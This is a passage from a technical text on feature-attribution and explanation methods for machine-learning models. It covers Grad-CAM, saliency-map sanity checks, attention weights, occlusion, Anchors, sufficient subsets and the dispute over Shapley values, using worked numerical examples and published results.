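| Map B, slope | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Actual contribution to the score | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| Grad-CAM before step 5 | 4 | 1 | −2 |
| Grad-CAM | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The average slopes are 2 for map A and −1 for map B. Grad-CAM gives the left cell the highest score, although that cell lowers the class score. The class score is 2, but the Grad-CAM values sum to 3 before rectification and 5 after.

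Draelos and Carin (2020) identified this problem in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* and proposed leaving out the averaging. HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own slope, which is gradient × input applied to the feature maps instead of the pixels. If the network ends in a single fully connected layer, the results are the actual contributions in the table, which sum to the class score apart from the bias. In their tests on photographs, Grad-CAM often highlighted larger and rounder regions than HiResCAM.

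Some networks average each feature map into one number before a single final layer. All the slopes within a map are then equal, so step 3 loses no information and Grad-CAM matches HiResCAM. Before rectification, Grad-CAM's values sum to the class score apart from the bias. Whether Grad-CAM is complete at the level of the feature maps therefore depends on the network's final layers.

### What the heat map leaves out

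Rectification removes the evidence against a class. In the example, the right cell lowers the score by 2 but is blank on the heat map, like a cell with no effect. Selvaraju and colleagues used rectification because negative cells probably belong to other objects, and their maps located objects less well without it. Users who want to see the negative evidence can reverse the sign of the slopes, which highlights regions whose removal would raise the class score.

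A Grad-CAM map is only as detailed as the grid of the convolutional layer it uses. In VGG-16, the last convolutional layer has 14 × 14 cells, so each cell covers about 16 × 16 pixels of a standard 224-pixel image. The map can show where a cat is, but not whether the network used its stripes. Guided Grad-CAM adds fine detail by multiplying the enlarged map by the output of guided backpropagation, so it has the same faults as that method.

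Software also rescales the map to run from 0 to 1, so the map no longer shows how strong the evidence is. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a boxer dog and a cat until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability of 0.9999 and "boxer" a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. Grad-CAM for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. They describe this as robustness to adversarial noise, but it also means that a convincing map for a class is not evidence that the network predicts that class.

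### Randomisation tests

A heat map can look convincing because it follows the outlines of the image, whatever the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues devised two tests to detect such maps. In the first, they replace the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compare the new maps with the original ones. In the second, they shuffle the labels of the training images and train a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. A map that explains what a network has learned should change in both tests.

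They tested Inception v3, a large image network, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing:

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Large change | Large change |
| Grad-CAM | Clear change | Map breaks into separate pieces |
| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients | Outline remains, signs change | Outline remains, signs change |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but still covers most of the digit |

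"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised the models' weights and found that the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed. It concluded that these two methods fail its tests and that gradients and Grad-CAM pass. But Grad-CAM's result depends on the measure. On structural similarity (SSIM), which compares small patches of two images, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two failing methods.

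The outlines can come from the calculation itself. Multiplying an image of a digit by random numbers gives a noisy picture of the same digit, so any method that multiplies by the input will show the input's shape. Convolution has a similar effect. In a network with one 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge, so the gradient map shows edges even if the filter is random.

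### Criticism of the tests

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note About*, defended Integrated Gradients in reply to an earlier version of the work. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores zero in any network, and nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black. If the comparison also ignores the signs of the scores, these shared zeros raise the rank correlation close to 1. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero. When they ignored the signs but left out the black pixels, it fell to about 0.4, the same as for two random vectors multiplied by the same image.

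This shows that Integrated Gradients does depend on the model's weights, at least on digits. It does not help someone looking at a heat map that omits the signs of the scores, because the digit would still be visible. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM essentially edge detectors and describes Integrated Gradients and gradient × input as "also not so convincing".

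Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute failures in the original test to its choice of task. When a digit is the only object in an image, a correct map and a map from an untrained network may both highlight it. They built tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. The untrained network's maps covered both photographs, while the trained network's maps covered the relevant one. This held for gradients and for guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test.

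Their evidence is mainly example images. It shows that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned, but it does not change the result on ordinary photographs. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) add in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* that the conclusions for images do not carry over directly to text.

Binder and colleagues explain why a good map may change little when a model's upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, no random layer above them can, so the patch should stay blank. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. If one group of neurons is at least five times as active as another of the same size, their formula gives at most about a 6% chance that random weights let the less active group outweigh a positive contribution from the more active one.

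*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two revised versions of the test. One averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing, so that a method gains less from being noisy. Gradients and SmoothGrad did worse under this version, while guided backpropagation's result barely changed. The largest gap in similarity between methods fell from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The noise that this averaging removes therefore accounts for only about a tenth of the gap. The other version randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes, which avoids comparing two maps pixel by pixel.

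### Current use of the tests

Researchers still run randomisation tests, usually alongside other checks. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists the weight test as a measure of fidelity. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the criticism by Binder and colleagues and uses the test as a "complementary diagnostic tool". In its experiment, maps from SplitLRP, a propagation method, kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after the last three layers of VGG-16 were randomised. This result shows whether one method's maps change, while Binder and colleagues object to using the test to rank methods, but it covers only the top layers.

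*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) avoids the problem of intact lower layers by randomising every weight. The check is especially relevant because the paper's maps look like the output of an edge detector. On 100 photographs, the maps before and after randomisation had a correlation of 0.28, and the selected regions overlapped by 4%. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) instead randomises ten layers chosen at random and adds a test that shuffles the image's pixels.

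A method can pass the randomisation test and still produce inaccurate maps. Grad-CAM passes, even according to its critics, yet it can highlight the wrong cell, as in the example above. Failing is more informative, provided that the randomisation changed the network's behaviour and the measure kept the signs of the scores.

### Attention weights

Many language networks contain attention layers, which give each word a weight of zero or more and pass on the weighted average of the words' internal representations. The weights sum to 1 whatever the output is, so they show how the layer mixed the words but not how much each word added to the output.

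Suppose that three words have attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that their representations have values of 0, 2 and −4. Multiplying each weight by its value gives contributions of 0, 0.6 and −0.4, which sum to an output of 0.2. The word with the largest weight contributes nothing, and the word with the smallest weight lowers the output by 0.4, but you could not tell this from the weights alone.

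Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether the weights work as explanations in practice. They mostly used recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, on tasks such as classifying film reviews and answering questions. They found three problems:

- The weights correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word.
- Shuffling the weights among the words often changed the output very little.
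- For many texts, they could find a very different set of weights that gave almost the same output.

One likely reason is that a recurrent network mixes each word's representation with those of its neighbours before the attention layer. If the representations are all similar, any weighted average of them is similar too.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights one text at a time, without checking whether any trained network would produce them. They also argued that finding a second explanation does not make the first one false. In one of their tests, fixed equal weights worked about as well as learned ones on a dataset of news articles and another of online discussion posts, so attention had little to explain on those datasets.

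On other datasets, they trained whole networks to match the original predictions while using attention weights as different as possible from the original ones. They then gave each set of weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. This network performed better with the original weights than with equal weights, and usually performed poorly with the deliberately different ones. The original weights therefore contained useful information about the words that the alternatives lacked.

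The experiments are compatible, because attention weights can carry information about which words matter for a task even if a network can reach the same output with other weights. Neither result shows that a weight measures a word's effect on the output. To measure that effect, a user has to account for the representations as well, or remove the word and run the network again.

### Where these scores fit

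Gradients suit questions about small changes, such as which measurement would alter a prediction most if it were slightly wrong. The features need comparable units, because the gradient for a length in metres is 100 times the gradient for the same length in centimetres.

Grad-CAM is better suited to finding an object in an image. Selvaraju and colleagues tested this on the ImageNet localisation task, in which a method has to name the main object and draw a box around it. They kept the cells above 15% of the map's maximum and drew the box around the largest connected region. With VGG-16, the error rates for a single guess were:

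| Method | Localisation error | Classification error |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 56.5% | 30.4% |
| Gradient saliency | 61.1% | 30.4% |
| CAM, with a modified and retrained network | 57.2% | 33.4% |

VGG-16 misclassified 30.4% of the images, and a wrong class counts as a localisation error, so its localisation error could not fall below 30.4% with any heat map. Among the images it classified correctly, Grad-CAM located the object in about 62% and gradient saliency in about 56%. The network was trained only on class labels, without bounding boxes.

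Grad-CAM can locate an object without showing what the network used to classify it. The researchers covered patches of 2,510 images and measured how much the class score changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.25 with Grad-CAM's scores and 0.17 with those of guided backpropagation, so Grad-CAM did better, but the agreement was still weak.

Grad-CAM locates important image regions only roughly, but that can be enough to find a fault in a network. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from a search engine. It did well on other images from the same source but reached only 82% accuracy on a more balanced test set. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network was relying on gender. The researchers then counted the training images and confirmed the imbalance: 78% of the doctors were men and 93%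 of the nurses were women. When they added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the total number of images the same, accuracy rose to 90%.

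## Occlusion, Anchors and sufficient subsets, which query the model without summing

Gradients, Grad-CAM and attention weights are computed from a neural network's internals. Occlusion and Anchors need only the model's outputs, but their results do not sum to the output either. Occlusion scores each feature, while Anchors returns a short list of features that, when held fixed, almost always keep the model's decision the same. A stricter version guarantees that the decision cannot change, but proving this requires access to the model's internals.

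### Occlusion

Occlusion replaces a feature with a neutral value, such as a grey square in a photograph, and records how far the output falls. The user moves the square across the image and draws a heat map of the drops. Covering a standard 224×224-pixel image in 16×16-pixel patches takes 196 queries. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, distinguishes occlusion from omission, which deletes the feature. Omission suits text models that accept inputs of any length.

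On the worked model, 2·x1 + 4·x2·x3, the drops are 2, 4 and 4, which count the joint effect of x2 and x3 twice.

Redundant features have the opposite problem. The function max(x1, x2) outputs 1 at (1, 1), and removing either feature leaves the output at 1, so both features score zero. Yet removing them together lowers the output to 0. In a photograph, covering one of a dog's ears may change nothing while the other ear is visible. Larger patches hide more of the redundant evidence but locate it less precisely.

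Camburu also warns that occlusion and omission can create inputs unlike anything in the training data. A drop in the model's output may then show how the model reacts to a grey square rather than how much it relied on the ear.

### Permutation importance and RISE

Permutation importance applies the same idea to a whole dataset. The user shuffles one feature's values among the rows and measures how much the model's error rises, which requires knowing the correct answers. The result describes the model's accuracy over many inputs, not a single prediction.

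Suppose the worked model predicts perfectly on data in which each feature is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. Shuffling x1 shifts the output by 2 in half of the rows, so the mean squared error rises by 2. Shuffling x2 matters only where x3 is 1, so it shifts the output by 4 in a quarter of the rows, and the error rises by 4. Shuffling x3 also raises the error by 4. These increases sum to 10, but shuffling all three features raises the error by only 8, because the scores for x2 and x3 again both include the interaction. When features are correlated, shuffling also creates combinations that never occur, as the interventional average does.

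RISE uses random masks to hide many parts of an image at once. It queries the model on each masked image and scores each pixel by the average output over the masks that leave it visible. The masks are coarse grids enlarged to the size of the image, so they hide neighbouring pixels together.

Across all eight masks of the worked model, the average output is 3 when x1 is present, and the same holds for x2 and x3, so RISE gives each feature a score of 3. A feature that the model ignored would still score 2, the average output over all masks, so a RISE score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. Subtracting the average output when the feature is absent gives 2 for each feature, the same scores as LIME with equal weights. Game theorists call these differences Banzhaf values. They sum to the output here, but not in general. For x1·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), each is 0.25, so they sum to 0.75,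 while the output is 1.

RISE can detect redundancy because it removes several features at a time. For max(x1, x2) at (1, 1), each feature scores 1, while a feature with no effect on the output would score 0.75.

### How Anchors finds a rule

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) proposed Anchors to correct a weakness of LIME, their earlier method. A LIME explanation of a positive prediction for "This movie is not bad" may give "not" a positive weight without showing which other sentences that weight applies to. A reader might then expect "not" to favor a positive prediction for "This movie is not very good", where it does the opposite.

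An anchor is a rule with clear limits, such as "if 'not' and 'bad' both appear, the prediction is positive". Two numbers describe it:

- **Precision:** among altered inputs that satisfy the rule, the share that get the original prediction.
- **Coverage:** the share of all altered inputs that satisfy the rule.

Anchors searches for the rule with the greatest coverage among those with a precision of at least 95%. A rule that fixes every feature always meets this threshold, but it applies to almost no inputs.

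To apply this to the worked model, suppose that it decides "yes" when its output is at least 4, and that each absent feature takes any value between 0 and 1 with equal probability. At (1, 1, 1) the output is 6, so the decision is "yes". The possible rules have these precisions:

| Features fixed at 1 | Share of "yes" decisions |
|---|---|
| none | 5% |
| x1 | 15% |
| x2 alone, or x3 alone | 25% |
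| x1 and x2, or x1 and x3 | 50% |
| x2 and x3 | 100% |
| x1, x2 and x3 | 100% |

The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. Here it would add x2 or x3 first, because each gives a precision of 25%, and then the other, which raises the precision to 100%. The anchor is {x2, x3}.

Anchors estimates these percentages from samples, concentrating its queries on the rules still in contention. At each step, it samples from the rule with the highest estimated precision and from the rival with the highest upper confidence limit, until it can tell them apart to within a tolerance of 0.1. It also keeps the ten best rules at each stage, so that one bad early choice does not ruin the result. Ribeiro and colleagues report that an explanation took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

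An anchor's precision depends on how the method alters the rest of the input. For text, the published method replaces words outside the anchor with similar words of the same part of speech. For tables, it takes the values of the other features from real rows, and for images, it covers the patches outside the anchor with part of another picture.

Some of the resulting rules expose faults in the model. One system answered "dog" to "What animal is featured in this picture?", and the anchor was the single word "What". The system also answered "dog" when asked what floor was featured in the picture. For a model that predicted whether released prisoners would be rearrested, one anchor included being male and black, and Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that using the model for bail decisions would be unfair.

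### Do the rules help people?

Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students with some training in machine learning to predict what a model would do on new inputs. The students could answer "I don't know". On census data about incomes and on the rearrest data, one explanation gave these results:

| Data and explanation | Share of inputs answered | Share of answers correct | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
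| Income, LIME | 89% | 68% | 28.5 |
| Income, Anchors | 43% | 100% | 13.0 |
| Rearrest, LIME | 55% | 98% | 24.6 |
| Rearrest, Anchors | 25% | 98% | 14.4 |

On the income data, students with an anchor answered about 43% of the questions and made no mistakes. Students with LIME got about 61% right and 28% wrong. Anchors is therefore the better choice when a wrong guess is worse than no guess. On the rearrest data, LIME was just as accurate, and students could answer more than twice as many questions with it. After a second explanation, LIME was slightly more accurate on the income data (90% against 87%), and Anchors was much more accurate on the rearrest data (96% against 73%). Students were faster with anchors throughout, and 21 of the 26 preferred them.

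Anchors become long when a prediction is close to the model's decision boundary. For one person, the model gave a 57% probability of a high income, and the anchor needed nine of the twelve features. A rule this long applies to hardly anyone else, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME may be more useful in these cases.

### Differences between the method and its software

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022), in *A Sea of Words*, found that the released Anchors software for text differs from the published method. By default, it replaces each word outside the candidate rule with "UNK" half the time at random, which produces meaningless sentences. It also looks for the shortest rule instead of the one with the greatest coverage, because calculating coverage takes a lot of computation.

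One analysis of Anchors covers a version that checks every possible rule, for classifiers based on word counts. This version never includes a word that the classifier ignores. For a linear classifier, it picks the words with the largest positive coefficients, after giving more weight to words that are rare in the dataset.

However, it can omit a word that the decision depends on if the word occurs often. Suppose a classifier answers "positive" only if a review contains both "good" and "service", and a review uses "good" five times and "service" once. The software replaces each copy of "good" separately, so all five disappear in only 1 of 32 samples. A rule with "service" alone therefore has a precision of 97%, and the explanation omits "good". LIME avoids this problem by removing all copies of a word together.

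### Minimal sufficient subsets

Anchors accepts a rule that fails for up to one in twenty altered inputs. Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020) define a minimal sufficient subset in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* as a set of features that gives the same prediction on its own as the full input, while no smaller part of the set does. They delete the other features or replace them with a baseline.

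A stricter definition requires the decision to stay the same whatever values the other features take. For the worked model, with inputs between 0 and 1, both definitions give only {x2, x3}. With x2 and x3 at 1, the output is at least 4 for every x1, while any set missing either feature allows a "no". But if x1 could fall to −1, the output could fall to 2, and {x2, x3} would fail the stricter test while still passing the one against the baseline of zeros.

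The Shapley values of the model's output are 2 for all three features. They seem to contradict this answer partly because they explain the output rather than the decision. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the Shapley values of the decision against the baseline of zeros are 0, 0.5 and 0.5, so x1 gets no credit. Conversely, a subset that has to keep the output at exactly 6 must include all three features.

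### The "very good", "nice" and "good" model

Camburu and colleagues show that the two kinds of explanation can also differ when they explain the same output. Their example is a film-review model with four rules, which it tries in order:

1. If the review contains "very good", output 0.9.
2. Otherwise, if it contains "nice", output 0.7.
3. Otherwise, if it contains "good", output 0.6.
4. Otherwise, output 0.

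For the review "The movie was good, it was actually nice", the output is 0.7 and the minimal sufficient subset is {"nice"}. The Shapley values are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good", because "good" would raise the output to 0.6 if "nice" were absent. A reader could not tell from these scores alone whether the model needs both words or only one.

For "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", the output is 0.9:

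| Word | Shapley value | Drop when removed | In the minimal sufficient subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.417 | 0.2 | yes |
| nice | 0.367 | 0 | no |
| very | 0.117 | 0.2 | yes |

The Shapley values give "nice" about three times as much credit as "very", although the model never reaches the rule for "nice". This happens because they average over cases where other words are missing, and "nice" is valuable in those cases. The sufficient subset describes only the rule the model applied to the full review. Camburu and colleagues regard both explanations as correct.

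Intuition does not settle whether an explanation should divide credit among features or identify a sufficient subset. Lundberg and Lee asked people to divide credit for max(5, 4, 0), presented as a story about three people whose pay depended on their highest score. Everyone chose the Shapley values of 3, 2 and 0. A sufficient subset would contain only the person who scored 5. Camburu and colleagues point out that Lundberg and Lee's paper does not report the number of participants or their instructions.

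### Cases where each type misleads

A sufficient subset can omit evidence that cancels out. Camburu and colleagues describe a model that adds scores for three aspects of a beer, giving 1 for an amazing appearance, 0.6 for a good smell and −0.6 for a bad taste. The subset {"amazing", "appearance"} is enough to reach the total of 1, so the explanation leaves out the smell and the taste. The Shapley values include both, but "smell" gets 0.15 and "taste" only 0.03, although the model treats the aspects equally.

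Shapley values can mislead when removing a word changes what another word refers to. A second model scores only the smell and links each adjective to the nearest aspect. It outputs −0.3 for "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell", and the sufficient subset is {"peculiar", "smell"}. But without "Tastes", the model links "horrible" to the smell. As a result, "Tastes" gets a Shapley value of 0.26 and "horrible" gets −0.14, close to the −0.13 for "peculiar".

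The same kind of error can create a false sufficient subset. A third model scores only the taste in the review "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing." If "smell" and the first "amazing" are missing, the model links the second "amazing" to the taste, so "Tastes" and the second "amazing" count as a sufficient subset. The Shapley values are more informative, with 0.42 for the first "amazing" and 0.08 for the second.

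An input can also have more than one genuine sufficient subset. In "Tastes good, refreshing", "Tastes" with either adjective is enough for the third model's output. Many programs return only one subset. SIS returns several but requires them not to overlap, so it would miss the second one here because both contain "Tastes". Camburu and colleagues suggest using both kinds of explanation. In the first film review, a reader would then learn that "nice" is enough, and that "good" is redundant there but still matters to the model.

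### The objection to Shapley values

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) reject the view that both answers are acceptable. They use the strict definition of a sufficient subset and call the minimal ones abductive explanations. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation and irrelevant otherwise. They argue that a feature should score zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

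Their example has three features, each 0 or 1. The model returns x2 if x1 is 1, and x3 if x1 is 0. At (1, 0, 1) it returns 0. Fixing x1 and x2 guarantees this output, and x3 is irrelevant because the model doesn't use it when x1 is 1. Yet if all inputs are equally likely, x3 has a Shapley value of 1/8. When x1 is still unknown, learning that x3 is 1 raises the average output from 0.5 to 0.75.

The reverse happens at (1, 1, 1), where the model returns 1. The minimal sufficient subsets are {x1, x2} and {x2, x3}, so x1 is relevant, but its Shapley value is zero. Adding x1 raises the average output by 0.25 if only x2 is present and lowers it by 0.25 if only x3 is present, and the two effects cancel.

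Huang and Marques-Silva then checked all 65,536 yes-or-no functions of four such features:

| Problem, for at least one input | Share of functions |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature has a larger score than a relevant one, ignoring signs | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.90% |
| A relevant feature scores zero while an irrelevant one does not | 3.96% |

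These shares overstate how often the problem affects a single prediction, because a function is counted if any one of its 16 inputs shows the problem. The second problem occurred 105,184 times among about a million combinations of function and input, so it affects at most about a tenth of them. In models trained on six small datasets, it affected between 3% and 59% of inputs.

The worked model also has this problem. If absent inputs are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the Shapley values of its decision are about 0.12, 0.42 and 0.42. The irrelevant feature x1 gets some credit because it makes a "yes" more likely when x2 or x3 is unknown. A baseline of zeros removes that credit here, but not in general: in the three-feature example, it gives x3 a score of 0.5 at (1, 0, 1).

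### Replies to the objection

The distinction Camburu and colleagues drew in 2020 already suggests a reply. Shapley values measure average effects, and x3 has one, whereas relevance concerns only whether the feature can help guarantee this one decision. A score of 1/8 is therefore wrong as a measure of relevance, but not as a measure of average effect.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) responds with a test that does not mention explanations. The test looks for the smallest set of features whose values must change to alter the decision, and the paper proves that such a set never contains an irrelevant feature. At (1, 0, 1), changing x1 or x2 alone alters the decision, and changing x3 never helps. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) also argues from simplicity that an explanation that includes an irrelevant feature is needlessly long,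 because a smaller set without it is also sufficient.

These are good reasons not to use Shapley values to decide which features could change a decision, but some users may have a different question. A bank, for example, may want to know how much a customer's income raises its model's score on average.

The critics later narrowed their target. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, blame the value function and not the Shapley formula. A simple value function illustrates the remedy. Let it be 1 if the present features guarantee the decision and 0 if they do not:

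| Input and feature | Relevant | Shapley value, average output | Shapley value, guaranteed decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1), x1 | yes | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0, 1), x2 | yes | −0.375 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0, 1), x3 | no | 0.125 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1), x1 | yes | 0 | 0.167 |
| (1, 1, 1), x2 | yes | 0.375 | 0.667 |
| (1, 1, 1), x3 | yes | 0.125 | 0.167 |

An irrelevant feature never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one, so it always scores zero. A relevant feature does so at least once, and adding a feature never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so its score is always positive. The scores still have a fixed sum, but it is 1 for every decision and no longer shows how far the output is from a baseline.

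*Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) collects all the minimal sufficient subsets and combines them into one score per feature, without using Shapley values.

Both remedies need more computation. Huang and Marques-Silva note that for one class of logical circuits, ordinary Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time, but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete. Scores that are zero for exactly the irrelevant features would show which features are relevant, so no polynomial-time algorithm can compute them for these circuits unless P = NP.

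The dispute extends beyond yes-or-no outputs. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs a regression model with two real-valued features in which only the first determines whether the output stays at its original value of 1. The Shapley values still mislead about which feature matters.

### Why a guarantee needs the model's internals

Anchors can estimate that a rule holds for 95% of altered inputs, but sampling cannot rule out exceptions. If one input in a million breaks a rule, a test with 1,000 random inputs will miss it 99.9% of the time. Checking every input would rule out exceptions, but this is possible only for small problems.

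A proof therefore uses the model's structure. For a neural network, a program called a verifier takes the range of values each free feature can have and calculates bounds on every neuron, layer by layer, which requires the network's weights. If the bounds on the output stay on one side of the decision threshold, the decision cannot change.

Among methods that find sufficient subsets, Anchors is model-agnostic, while those that certify that a subset is sufficient are model-specific. Sufficient subsets are still implementation-invariant, even if a verifier can prove sufficiency more easily for one of two equivalent networks.

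### Which guarantees are practical

The usual algorithm starts with all features fixed and frees them one at a time, keeping each change if the verifier can still prove the decision. Freeing any feature in the resulting set would make the proof fail, but a different order might have led to a smaller set. Finding the smallest set is much harder because, for general neural networks, it can take exponentially many calls to the verifier, each of which solves an NP-hard problem.

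Neural additive models are an exception. They give each feature its own small network and add the results, so each free feature can lower the total by a separate amount. Suppose the output is 3 above the threshold and freeing three features could lower it by at most 1, 1.5 and 4. Freeing the first two lowers the output by at most 2.5, which keeps it above the threshold, so only the third has to stay fixed. The number of verifier calls grows only linearly with the model's size.

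Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) proved in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that the problem becomes as hard as for general networks when some of the small networks read several features together, even if each reads at most a fixed number of features. The difficulty arises because the small networks can share features, so one free feature can affect several of them in different directions.

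They found two ways around this. The first, strong sufficiency, picks the worst value of a shared feature separately for each small network. In their example, two networks share x2. One outputs −2 when x2 is 0 and 3 when x2 is 1, and the other does the reverse. The true sum is 1 in both cases, so x2 does not need to be fixed. Strong sufficiency also considers the impossible case in which both output −2, so it keeps x2 fixed. It never accepts an insufficient set, but it may fix more features than necessary. Its advantage is that the worst-case losses add up, and an optimisation program can search for the smallest set.

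The second way applies when the interactions form small separate groups. The method merges all networks that share features, directly or through other networks, and treats each group as one component. The result is then the smallest set that is sufficient in the ordinary sense. The worked model has two such groups, {x1} and {x2, x3}. Its output is 2 above the threshold of 4. Freeing x1 can lower the output by as much as 2, while freeing x2, x3 or both can lower it by as much as 4, so only x1 can be free.

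Refaeli and colleagues tested both methods on nine tabular datasets, using models with interactions between pairs of features. They compared them with two versions of the one-at-a-time algorithm, which used the same verifier:

| | Smallest average set | Shortest average time |
|---|---|---|
| Strong sufficiency | 4 of 9 datasets | 8 of 9 datasets |
| Separate groups | 9 of 9 datasets | 7 of 9 datasets |

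The gains varied widely between datasets. On HELOC, a credit dataset, the method for separate groups fixed 21% of the features on average, compared with 55% and 62% for the other algorithms, and took about 12 minutes per explanation, compared with 50 minutes or more. On California housing data, it fixed 15.7% of the features, compared with 15.8% for the better of the other algorithms, and was about five times slower.

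These guarantees hold only when each free feature stays within 0.1 of its original value. On the breast cancer data, the sets contained less than 2% of the features on average, which suggests that many were empty. An empty set means that no change within this limit alters the prediction, but it does not show which measurements the model relied on.

Adding larger interactions made the models more accurate but the explanations harder to find. On the bike-sharing data, accuracy rose from 91.6% with interactions between pairs of features to 93.0% with groups of up to four. With interactions among two or three features, the method found the smallest set for every input, but with four it did not always finish.

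## Interactions between features and the limits of one number each

For the worked model, the minimal sufficient subset {x2, x3} shows that two features work together, but the Shapley values of 2, 2 and 2 do not. Many other models get those same Shapley values at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros:

| Model | Score of x2 | Gain from adding x2 to the baseline | Loss from removing x2 from the input |
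|---|---|---|---|
| 2·x1 + 2·x2 + 2·x3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2·x1 + 4·x2·x3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 6·x1·x2·x3 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

A score of 2 predicts both changes correctly only when the model is additive. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) point out in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that no one can tell from the scores alone whether the model is additive.

A feature can take part in several interactions and still score zero. In the model 4·x1·x2 − 4·x1·x3, x1 gets 2 from one product and −2 from the other, so its Shapley value is 0, even though x2 and x3 have no effect without it.

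### Why there is no single additive summary

One number per feature forces a choice about who gets the joint effects. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, describe two extremes. A main effect leaves interactions out, and a total effect gives each feature the whole of every interaction it takes part in. Shapley values lie between them:

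| Summary of the worked model | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main effects | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Shapley values | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Total effects | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

Requiring the scores to sum to 6 allows more than one allocation, because 2, 0 and 4 also sum to 6. Tan and colleagues regard all such allocations as valid and see no way to measure which is better.

One study tested global explanations, which draw one curve per feature for the whole model. Its test function contained the term x1·x2, with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1. With either feature fixed, this product averages to zero, so the curves for x1 and x2 showed no trace of the interaction. Other interactions did not average out, and each explanation method absorbed them into its curves slightly differently.

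### A two-year-old on the Titanic

Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, show how much the summaries can differ for one prediction. They trained a random forest to predict whether a Titanic passenger survived, using age, sex and ticket class. The model gave a two-year-old boy in second class a survival probability of 0.964, against an average of about 0.41.

They explained this prediction with LIME, SHAP and Break Down. Break Down fixes the features one at a time in a chosen order and credits each with the resulting change in the average output, so it gives a single row of the table of orders that defines the Shapley value.

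| Feature | LIME | SHAP | Break Down: sex, class, age | Break Down: sex, age, class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | −0.16 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Sex | 0.41 | −0.09 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Class | −0.03 | 0.24 | −0.07 | 0.48 |

The two Break Down explanations differ on whether travelling in second class helped the boy. Starting from the prediction for a male passenger, adding his class lowers the predicted probability by 6.6 percentage points, while adding his age instead raises it by 26.6. These changes sum to 20 points, but adding both age and class raises the probability by 74.6 points, so the other 54.6 come from the interaction. Break Down assigns all of this to whichever of the two features comes last. Gosiewska and Biecek explain that most second-class passengers were adults, whose chances were poor, while small children in second class had very good chances.

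SHAP averages over all six orders, so it splits the interaction between the two features and gives both positive scores. Its score of 0.24 for class is a reasonable average, but it does not show that class lowers the prediction when the boy's age is unknown.

LIME even reverses the signs for age and sex. Gosiewska and Biecek suggest that interactions may be the cause. Interactions may not be the only cause, because LIME also groups ages into ranges, samples its own altered passenger records and does not require the scores to sum to the output.

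### iBreakDown

Their remedy, iBreakDown, allows a pair of features to share one entry in the explanation. It has three steps:

1. Fix each feature alone and record the change in the average output.
2. Fix each pair and subtract the two separate changes. What remains is the pair's interaction.
3. Rank the features and pairs by the size of these effects. Go down the list, fixing each entry whose features are all still free and crediting it with the change in the average output.

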